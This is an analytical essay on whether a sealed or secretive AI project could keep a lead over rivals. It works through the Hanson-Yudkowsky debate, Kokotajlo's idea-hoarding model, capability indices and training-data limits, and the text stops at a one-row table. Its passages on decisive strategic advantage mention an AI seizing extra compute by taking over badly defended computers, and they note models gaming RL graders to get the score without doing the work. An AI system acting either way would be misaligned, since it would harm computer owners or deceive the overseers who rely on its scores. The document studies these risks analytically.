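# Can an isolated AI project keep a lead without outside data and research?

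## What counts as an isolated AI project, and what counts as a lead?

An isolated AI project is a company, laboratory or government programme that develops artificial intelligence while limiting what it exchanges with outsiders. Most AI development depends heavily on such exchange. Companies train their models on text that other people wrote, build on methods that other researchers published, and cover part of the cost by selling access to the models. A project that limits some of these exchanges keeps its discoveries from rivals, but it may lose more in data, research or revenue than it gains from secrecy. This matters because some writers expect one project to pull far ahead of the others, perhaps far enough to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let its holder dominate the world. Whether isolation would help such a project depends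 on what goes into a model and what counts as being ahead.

### How a leading language model is made

The most capable general AI systems today are large language models, and developers make them in three stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and many skills. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, over a billion images and over a million hours of audio. The material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from OpenAI's own crawler, partners' private datasets and other models. Anthropic's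 *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired. Most of these sources lie outside the company training the model. Some also contain outside research, since OpenAI's crawler visits academic, patent and technical repositories and the model learns from other people's findings there.

A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so people teach it to do so in the next stage. Developers train the model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then have people compare pairs of answers and train the model to favour the kind those people prefer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes hiring crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and probe the model for weaknesses. OpenAI and its vendors pay experienced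 professionals to produce examples of real office work. Both companies may also train on chats and coding sessions from paying and non-paying users, subject to the users' settings. Even a fully isolated project could still use one source that Anthropic lists, which is data from its own employees' use of internal models.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. The scores ideally come from a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer without a person, such as a proof checker, the rules of a game, or a unit test (a short program that tests whether other code works). OpenAI uses RL to teach its models to reason before they answer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, describe models working inside RL environments, which are simulated workplaces,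 programs or problem sets. One environment might contain software with a bug and a failing test, and another might contain a copy of a spreadsheet program and a request for a table of revenue by region. The model tries each task many times, a grader scores every attempt, and training favours whatever the better attempts had in common.

The model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves, because the method works by comparing attempts. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 tries, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A project therefore needs a steady supply of new and harder tasks. Much of that supply comes from outside the project, from startups and data vendors that sell most tasks for $200 to $2,000 each. Good tasks are hard to build because models find ways to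 get the score without doing the work, and a builder may have to fix a grader many times before it is reliable.

All three stages use methods from outside research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, in a 2017 paper.

Every project also takes in computing power, which is its largest expense. According to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customers pay for part of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. But customers also use computing power that could go to research, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports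 that Anthropic schedules its training around customers' peak hours.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion, spent $2.7 billion on the computing power to serve its customers, and spent $4.1 billion on training. If it had turned those customers away, it would have lost the roughly $1.8 billion that sales contributed towards training. Investors had to cover the rest of the training bill, and they were presumably paying for the prospect of more customers. A project without any customers would need a funder with other motives, such as a state.

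### One-way closed and sealed projects

Isolation ranges from one-way closed projects to sealed ones. A one-way closed project uses outside data and research but releases none of its own. A sealed project neither releases anything nor takes in new outside data or research. It would keep whatever it held on the day it closed, including its copy of the web, its library of published papers and its researchers' knowledge. It could still buy chips and electricity, since the definition covers only information, but it could not have public users.

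Today's leading companies are close to the one-way closed case, since they read the open literature but publish little of their best work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose each year, found that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 devotes three paragraphs of its more than 200 pages to the training data and process. Fortune (2026) reports that managers at Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

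None of these companies is a pure case, though. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, according to a count by the research firm Zeki, cited in Fortune. Zeki's researchers also suspect that the stricter publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff, so even one-way closure may have a drawback. And a company that sells access to a model gives customers the model's answers, which makes distillation possible, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

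A sealed project would have to make its own substitutes for what it gave up, such as synthetic data and self-play. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model instead of people. In self-play, a model sets its own problems or opponents and learns from the results. Companies that are far from sealed already use synthetic data routinely. OpenAI used three of its earlier models, along with specialised internal and third-party models, to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, partly to fill in subjects and languages where material was scarce. Of these models, a sealed project would lose only the third-party ones. It would also lose the new human text that is now used in training alongside synthetic data, and the effect of that loss is harder to estimate.

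### Leads in months and leads in capability

People in the field usually state a lead in time. A project is three months ahead if its nearest rival now stands where the project stood three months ago. The alternative is to state the lead in capability, as the difference between what the two projects' best models can do today. One converts into the other:

capability gap = pace of progress × time

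The pace here is the leader's average pace over the months in question. Under this formula, if progress keeps speeding up, the capability gap can grow without limit even while a rival stays exactly three months behind.

Putting numbers on this takes a scale for capability. The usual raw material is the benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, but a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by merging many benchmarks, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped to write, though Epoch runs the index independently. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets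 out, the index assigns every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit the known results under the rule

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

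On this scale, the best available model has improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason. Epoch AI estimates that models without that training improved by 6 points a year before then. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If progress were ten times as fast, as it might be if AI systems took over much of the research, the same lead would equal 35 points.

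The rule above turns these gaps back into test scores. Epoch assigns a difficulty of 145.4 points to both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A rival at 145.4 points should score 50% on each. WeirdML has a shallow slope and ARC-AGI has a steep one. A leader three months ahead should score as follows.

| Pace (ECI points a year) | Three-month lead (points) | Leader on WeirdML | Leader on ARC-AGI |
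|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 53% | 58% |
| 14 | 3.5 | 57% | 68% |
| 140 | 35 | 94% | over 99.9% |

Many users would struggle to notice a three-month lead at today's pace of progress. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be roughly the gap between GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in March 2023), which scores 126, and Claude Fable 5 (released by Anthropic in June 2026), which scores 162.

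Leads measured this way are much less certain than the decimals suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either side of the estimate. At the present pace, three points is nearly a three-month lead. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index to new results. In the data used for Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, which ran to late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.7 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the 1 September data, the gap was 7.1 points, an increase equal to almost four months of progress.

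Converting a lead between points and months depends on what counts as catching up. In that comparison, Epoch found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 points. Those figures don't match, because at 14 points a year, four months comes to less than 5 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's lenient rule, which treated an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled datasets. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model to have a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months, or 7 points.

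A deeper objection is that points on the ECI scale may not represent equal amounts of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 shouldn't be assumed to add as much intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing of the points depends on modelling assumptions. The essay adds that people design benchmarks around the models of the day, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be an artefact of the tests. This objection seems right, and it weakens the capability measure more than the time measure. Calling a rival three months behind requires only ranking models and knowing their dates, whereas calling a 35-point gap ten times as large as a 3.5-point gap requires every point to mean the same amount. The index can support that assumption only for expected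 scores on tests like the ones it contains, and it doesn't show how much science, money or military power a point is worth.

An isolated project's lead would also be hard to measure in practice. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and companies sometimes withhold their most capable models. A sealed project would have no public score. Outsiders would have to guess at its lead, and so would the project, because it could run every test on its own models but would not know what its rivals had built since it cut itself off.

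Isolation slows both the project and its rivals. The project loses outside data, ideas and income, and has to replace them as far as it can with synthetic data, self-play and AI researchers. Its rivals can no longer read its work, although they can still read one another's. Whether the project keeps its lead depends on how much it loses, how much of that it can replace, and how fast its rivals follow without seeing its work.

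## Must a closed project out-invent the rest of the world to stay ahead?

A one-way closed project, which keeps its own work secret but can read what the rest of the world publishes, needs to out-invent only its nearest rival. The bar is much higher for a sealed project, which can't read outside research either. Even the best AI project does only part of the world's research, and everyone else can go on sharing with one another, so a sealed project would seem to need more new ideas than all of them combined. The economist Robin Hanson has made versions of this argument since the 1990s against scenarios in which one project takes off alone, and it is a strong objection when the project is sealed.

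### Hanson's objection

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, described a "local singularity", in which a small country or a large company makes an advance that helps it make further advances, until it is strong enough to take over everything. He argued that this would take a technology that is both very powerful and autonomous, meaning that progress in it depends only on advances in the same area, which a small group can keep producing at will. He knew of no such technology. Designing smaller chips, for example, keeps getting harder, and the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem. He added that when regions were isolated from one another in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

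In late 2008 Hanson debated the point with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they shared, and their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself, uses them to build still better tools, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

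The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before most people, and he led a skilled team that worked on it for years. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it much faster even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

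Engelbart is only one case, and a poor test of secrecy. As Yudkowsky pointed out, Engelbart doesn't seem to have tried to capture the value of his inventions, and the mouse spread around the world. His story counts against the idea that a small team with the right insight will get far ahead of everyone else, but it shows little about a large, rich project that keeps its results secret.

Hanson raised the same objection in 2014 against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Hanson's view, intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, and each task draws on many separate pieces of mental machinery. A system that was much better at inventing things in general would therefore need better versions of thousands of pieces. He did not believe that a project the size of the early nuclear weapons or rocket programmes could produce so much innovation. Better software makes it easier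 to write more software, but this feedback helps outsiders too, so the project gains on them only if the effect is stronger inside the project. Isolation would stop others from building on the project's work, but also deprive it of revenue that could help it grow.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson used citation counts to support the claim that progress consists mostly of small steps. The few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the distribution looks much the same in every field. He also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. The locomotive record seems to me the better evidence because it measures performance. Citations may mostly reflect the order in which researchers rank papers. If so, a field with a few enormous discoveries would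 show the same pattern as a field with none.

### Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected one project to jump ahead

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's team could never have taken over the world, because it didn't control enough of what it depended on. A team that writes better software still has to buy its chips from someone else and can't make them better or cheaper. An AI that could do AI research would be in a different position, because its product would be a better researcher.

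Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Suppose that researchers of fixed ability add m units of progress a year. After t years they have made

progress = m × t

Now suppose that the researchers' ability rises in proportion to the progress already made. If they start from one unit, the total after t years is

progress = e^(m × t)

The first grows linearly and the second grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected the real process to be less smooth than either. It might die out because each improvement led to too few others, or it might run away, like a pile of uranium in which each splitting atom splits more than one other on average. He thought a steady rise at a speed people could follow was unlikely, since it would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

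Hanson replied that economies are full of such feedback loops. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialisation, including in transport. These loops have usually added up to ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to a start-up's business plan that justifies forecasting billions in profit by showing that many possible models of demand give that result.

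Fast feedback does not by itself put one project ahead, since rivals' AI systems could improve themselves too. Yudkowsky had separate reasons for expecting a sudden jump by a single project. He thought AI depended heavily on a few deep insights, so a project that found one could be far ahead. He also thought AI systems with different designs would struggle to exchange improvements, because a part of one would not fit into another, so each project's gains would stay within that project. Finally, he thought an AI that was improving slowly might suddenly gain far more computing power by renting it or taking over badly defended computers.

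He also argues that a thousand scientists who read all the papers in a field and talk to one another might not match a single mind that had read them all and could connect their contents directly, just as four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. This matters for Hanson's comparison between one project and the whole world because, if it is right, counting the researchers outside a project overstates how well they can compete with it.

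Yudkowsky imagined a race between groups whose simulated researchers think ten thousand times faster than people, so that a lead of fifty minutes is worth almost a year of work. One group finds a way to make its researchers 50% faster and uses the extra time to find more improvements. Yudkowsky conceded that this advantage would not build up much if most of the research each group used came from outside it. This brings him fairly close to Hanson, and their remaining disagreement is largely about how much of AI research a single project could do itself.

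Bostrom's argument depends on a similar point, which he calls the crossover, after which a system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than other people's. He thought a takeoff was more likely to last between minutes and a few years than decades. To estimate the gap between competing projects, he looked at the gaps between countries that developed nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years and sometimes decades long. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the first project finishes before the second one starts. The argument is much weaker if the gap is a few months, which is how far Epoch AI found the best open-weight models to be behind the closed ones.

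Developments since 2008 count against some of both men's predictions. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that a small pool of programmers, and later electronic data, could teach it. He also expected different AI projects to have incompatible designs. Today nearly all the leading models share one design, the transformer, and learn largely from text written by people outside the projects. Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge on shared standards and that AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and pretraining comes close to that method.

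In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. But his mistake about speed doesn't settle the argument about locality, because several companies can advance quickly side by side. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as evidence for sudden local jumps.

### Kokotajlo's hoarding model

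During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned two ways a project might withdraw from an exchange of technology. It could build up private advantages while watching what others published (the one-way closed case), or it could rely on its own research alone (the sealed case). He thought either might be enough to win if the technology was steep enough that one more discovery could put its owner far ahead. The best-developed reply to Hanson's objection concerns the one-way closed case, although the objection is much stronger against the sealed case.

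The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made that reply in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He granted most of the sceptics' case, including that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many projects advancing together and no sudden jump. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

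In his model, each project produces innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all the published innovations plus its own hoard:

leader's ideas = public ideas + leader's hoard

rival's ideas = public ideas + rival's hoard

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

lead = leader's hoard − rival's hoard

The rest of the world can publish far more ideas than the leader produces without closing the gap, because the leader can use those ideas too. The leader only has to add to its hoard of private ideas faster than the second-best project adds to its own. Kokotajlo noted that the gap would widen even faster if having more ideas made a project better at finding new ones.

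I think this answers Hanson's comparison for a one-way closed project. The comparison treats everyone outside the project as a competitor, when most supply ideas to both the leader and its rivals. But this answer assumes that outside ideas are free. Companies also keep their methods private and sell only the products. A project that wants the benefit of those methods has to pay for it, and a project that sells nothing has less money to do so.

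### Leaks, sales and coalitions

In the model so far, hoarded ideas stay secret. Kokotajlo first considered whether leaks and spies might spread them. He doubted that leaks would speed up anywhere near as much as research, because they depend on people, companies and governments, which would still work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still took four years longer to make a bomb. As a counterexample, he gave England, which tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. However, he thought that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He said he wasn't particularly confident about any of this.

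The Soviet case probably makes secrecy look more effective than it is. A country that has stolen a bomb design still has to build the industry that makes the uranium or plutonium, so the four years include more than the time it took ideas to spread. An AI rival that learns a better way to train a model may already own the computers it needs.

Selling a product can also reveal ideas, if buyers can work out how it was made. Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could avoid this for about five years by living on money from investors, a parent company or a government. His example was DeepMind, which he roughly estimated was losing its parent company a billion dollars a year. Staying in the race now costs more, and Anthropic spent nearly ten times that sum on computing and infrastructure in one recent quarter. In the fast-moving economy that Kokotajlo assumes, a rival that sold its technology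 could also reinvest the proceeds while growth was high, and after a few years the closed project's backers might be poor by comparison. As a middle course, today's companies sell access to their models but keep the training methods secret, at the risk of distillation.

Rivals could also form a coalition and deny the leader their research. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress owes more to a few talented people talking face to face than to the separate actions of millions. A large coalition would also have trouble keeping its secrets, because any member could leak or sell them to the leader. Kokotajlo added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project, so one project would still end up ahead. That may be true, but the original leader would have lost its lead.

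Kokotajlo later changed his mind about the case as a whole. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he described one of his key arguments as "importantly flawed". He came to think that spreading progress across many projects works strongly against any one of them gaining such an advantage. The subtraction above is still correct, but it shows only that a one-way closed leader can widen its lead, and the wider lead may still be small.

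### The model with numbers

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the lead might be in this model. Suppose public research yields 10 ideas a month. The leader produces 6 more and its nearest rival 4, and both keep their own ideas private. The rival reads everything that is public.

If the leader is one-way closed, it gains 16 ideas a month to the rival's 14, so its lead grows by 2 a month even though it produces only 6 of the world's 20 new ideas. If it seals itself off, it gains only 6 a month while the rival still gains 14, so its lead shrinks by 8 a month. At that rate, a lead of 48 ideas, or three months' progress at its earlier pace of 16 a month, would be gone in six months.

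To avoid that, the sealed leader would have to produce more than 14 ideas a month, more than the public researchers and the rival combined. So Hanson's condition is the right one for a sealed project.

Giving up customers could erase the one-way closed leader's thin margin over the rival, which disappears if the leader's output falls by a third, from 6 ideas a month to 4. The surplus from sales covered about 44% of Anthropic's training bill in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If losing that income cut the leader's output by the same share, the leader would produce about 3.4 ideas a month and the rival would start to catch up. Output would probably fall by less than spending, because a project would cut its least promising work first.

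If the outside researchers shared their 10 ideas with the rival but not with the leader, the one-way closed leader would be as badly off as a sealed one. Withholding only 2 of the 10 from the leader would be enough to stop the lead from growing. Alternatively, the rival could pool its work with a third project that produced 3 ideas a month, and together they would have 7 to the leader's 6.

**Leaks.** Let λ be the share of the gap that leaks away each month. The one-way closed leader adds 2 ideas a month to the gap and loses λ times the gap, so the gap settles where the two are equal:

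gap = 2 / λ

If leaks alone would close half of any gap in six months, then λ is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116, and the gap settles at about 17 ideas, roughly one month's progress for the leader. An initial lead of 48 ideas would shrink towards 17, even though the leader out-invents its rival every month. To hold a three-month lead indefinitely, the leader would need to slow its leaks until they took almost 17 months to close half the gap.

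This ceiling assumes that the two projects' secrets leak to each other at the same rate. If only the leader leaked, the stock of ideas only it had would level off at about 52, while the rival's private stock grew by 4 every month. Starting 48 ideas ahead, the leader would fall behind in a little over a year. A leader with better security than its rival would do better, so security may matter as much as research.

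Kokotajlo's claim about leaks matters most when research accelerates. Suppose everyone, including public researchers, produces ideas ten times as fast. If leaks continue at the old rate, the ceiling on the lead rises tenfold to about 173 ideas, which is still a lead of about one month. If leaks also speed up tenfold, the ceiling stays at 17 ideas, which is now a lead of about three days.

A speed-up also shortens a project's existing lead, measured in time. A gap of 48 ideas was a three-month lead when the leader gained 16 ideas a month, but it is a nine-day lead at 160 a month. With no leaks at all, the leader would need almost 22 months to rebuild a three-month lead, and with leaks at the old rate it would never do so. So a project can't simply carry a lead of several months into a period of much faster progress unless the speed-up mostly stays inside the project.

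**AI researchers.** That exception is the sealed project's best chance of staying ahead. The research multiplier, m, is how many times faster a project's research goes with AI than without it. A sealed leader then produces 6 × m ideas a month, and whether it stays ahead depends on who else has the same AI help.

| Who has AI help | Sealed leader's ideas a month | Rival's ideas a month | Leader's gap grows if |
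|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 6m | 10 + 4 | m is above 2.33 |
| The leader and the rival | 6m | 10 + 4m | m is above 5 |
| Everyone, including public researchers | 6m | 10m + 4m | never |

With a multiplier of 3, if only the leader has it, the leader gains 18 ideas a month to the rival's 14 and pulls further ahead. If the rival has it too, the rival gains 22 a month and erases the 48-idea lead in a year. If everyone has it, the rival gains 42 a month and catches up in two months, three times as fast as if nobody had AI help. AI researchers therefore help a sealed project only to the extent that outsiders lack equally good ones, which is another form of Hanson's point about feedback.

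The second threshold also depends heavily on how productive the rival is. If the rival produced 5 ideas a month instead of 4, the leader would need a multiplier above 10, because what AI adds to the rival's output would offset most of what it adds to the leader's. A one-way closed leader doesn't have this problem, because equal help for everyone multiplies its monthly gain from 2 ideas to 2m.

### What the result rests on

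Ideas depend on one another, but the arithmetic simply adds them up. A new training method may be useless without a dozen small fixes, and if outsiders find the fixes, a sealed project has to find them itself. Ideas also help people find more ideas, as Kokotajlo noted. A one-way closed leader's gap would therefore widen faster than the model predicts, and sealing would slow a project more, since it would have fewer ideas to build on each month. Testing ideas takes computing power, too, so a project could have more ideas than it can test.

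The model also counts every idea as equally useful. If a few ideas matter far more than the rest, as Yudkowsky believed, then who finds them is partly luck. With the numbers above, and if every idea has the same chance of being a big one, the leader would find the next big idea 30% of the time, the rival 20%, and public researchers 50%. A one-way closed leader could use it in 80% of cases, and a sealed leader in only 30%. Big ideas would make the race less predictable, and a single one could give a sealed project a large lead. But sealing would still be a bad bet unless the project had some special reason to expect to find the big idea itself.

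Finally, the model assumes that no two groups find the same idea. Several groups often work on the same problem, and overlap weakens both of the main results. Suppose that half of what each private project discovers also turns up in public research. The one-way closed leader then gains less from its private discoveries, so its lead grows by 1 idea a month instead of 2. The sealed leader does better, because it rediscovers some of the public research it can no longer read, while half of the rival's private work duplicates what the rival could have read. The sealed leader's 48-idea lead now lasts eight months instead of six. The multiplier it needs falls from 2.33 to 2 if it alone has AI help, and from 5 to 2.5 if the rival has it too. It still falls behind if everyone has the same help.

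Of the invented numbers, the 10 public ideas a month matter most to a sealed project. If public research fell below 2 ideas a month, the sealed leader's 6 would exceed the rival's total gain, and the leader could cut itself off without its lead shrinking. A sealed project might therefore fare best if its rivals had already stopped sharing. The leading companies have moved in that direction by publishing less of their best work.

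## Which human data would a sealed project lose?

A project that seals itself off keeps the data it already has and loses whatever it would have received later. Pretraining relies mainly on existing data, since people wrote most of the web pages, books and code years ago and a project can copy them before it closes. Reinforcement learning depends much more on new data, because somebody has to supply harder tasks as the model improves. Warnings that AI is running out of data are mostly about existing data, which a sealed project would keep.

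### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, who put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They started from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

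Their central estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each of these numbers, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much loss of performance. They then multiplied their estimate by two to five, because a model can train on good text more than once. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens provide the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of training data. The 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

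The figure of 300 trillion therefore already includes repetition. The number of distinct usable tokens is closer to 100 trillion, which is a better guide to how much data a project could take with it when it was sealed.

To estimate when developers would use all of this, the authors made two projections and averaged them. One extended the past trend. Training datasets had grown 2.4 times a year and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The other started from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token, and a common rule of thumb recommends 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

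tokens = √(20/6 × operations)

so four times as much computation calls for twice as much text. The combined projection gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times the recommended tokens per parameter, the date moved to 2027, and with 100 times it moved to 2025.

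These dates are somewhat uncertain, since the same group forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised that forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text in training did little harm.

### How much of it leading models have used

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's statement that the world has reached "peak data". Published token counts support it, at least on quantity. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of open-weight models up to February 2026, lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024), 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 28.5 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The Chinese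 company DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion. Even if none of that data was repeated, it amounts to about a third of the distinct usable tokens on the public web.

At 2.4 times growth a year, the largest datasets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens by 2026, so the published counts have fallen behind the trend. The leading closed companies reveal less. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only a lower bound of 10 trillion. DeepSeek put its own model three to six months behind the best closed ones in reasoning, so its data is a reasonable but not firm guide to theirs.

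The counts also include text that models wrote. Models wrote 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. Developers may have stopped at 30 to 40 trillion tokens because they moved computing power to reinforcement learning, or because they had already used the best text and found the rest not worth training on. The second explanation would be worse for a sealed project, because most of its unused text would be of little value.

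A project can still get more out of text it has already collected. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, so a sealed project with a copy could continue this kind of work. But the gains from a fixed archive are limited, and careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text as well.

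### How far a fixed stock stretches

Researchers measure pretraining by loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repetition does to it. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size read 178 billion tokens once. The first ended with a loss only 0.5% higher, although it had seen a quarter as much different text. From all their runs, they fitted the rule

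effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

where U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of passes after the first. By this rule, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. No number of passes can be worth more than 16 times.

Later experiments were less favourable to heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes when the training budget per parameter was small, and after about ten when it was large. Repeating one portion of the text many times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

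Chai and Xiong's most important finding for a sealed project is that the best number of passes over a fixed text falls as the model grows, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. A sealed project would want larger models but would have no new text to train them on. Chai and Xiong's fitted curves predict that, past a certain point, further computation makes the model worse, whether the developer uses it for more parameters or more passes.

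That prediction holds for a single training recipe, and others make better use of the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Under ordinary training, the model eventually overfits, meaning it fits its training text too closely and predicts new text less well. The researchers improved results by making weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, up to 30 times stronger than usual. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, also helped.

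They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this approach could reach with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best ensemble they built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. The comparison let ordinary training repeat its text as often as was useful, so the gain is in addition to any from repetition. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained one small model on the output of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, ensembles trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

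*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a project of the research group Q Labs, matched the results of ordinary training on a billion tokens with only 100 million, using an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that sparse models, in which only some parameters are active at a time, can be trained on the same text more times before returns diminish.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the gains persist beyond that. But a stock of 60 trillion tokens is almost 40,000 times larger than 1.6 billion.

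### How long the stock would last

Suppose a project seals itself off with 60 trillion good tokens, having just trained a model on all of them once. Kim and colleagues cite a fourfold yearly increase in the computation that developers use for pretraining. By the square-root rule, the project's need for text then doubles every year. It would train on its stock twice after one year and four times after two. In the third year it would need eight passes, and by then the repeats would probably have lost much of their value. If the project stops at four passes, its text lasts two years. The table shows how this answer changes as each assumption changes separately.

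| Assumption | Years the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Four passes, with needs that start at 60 trillion tokens and double yearly | 2.0 |
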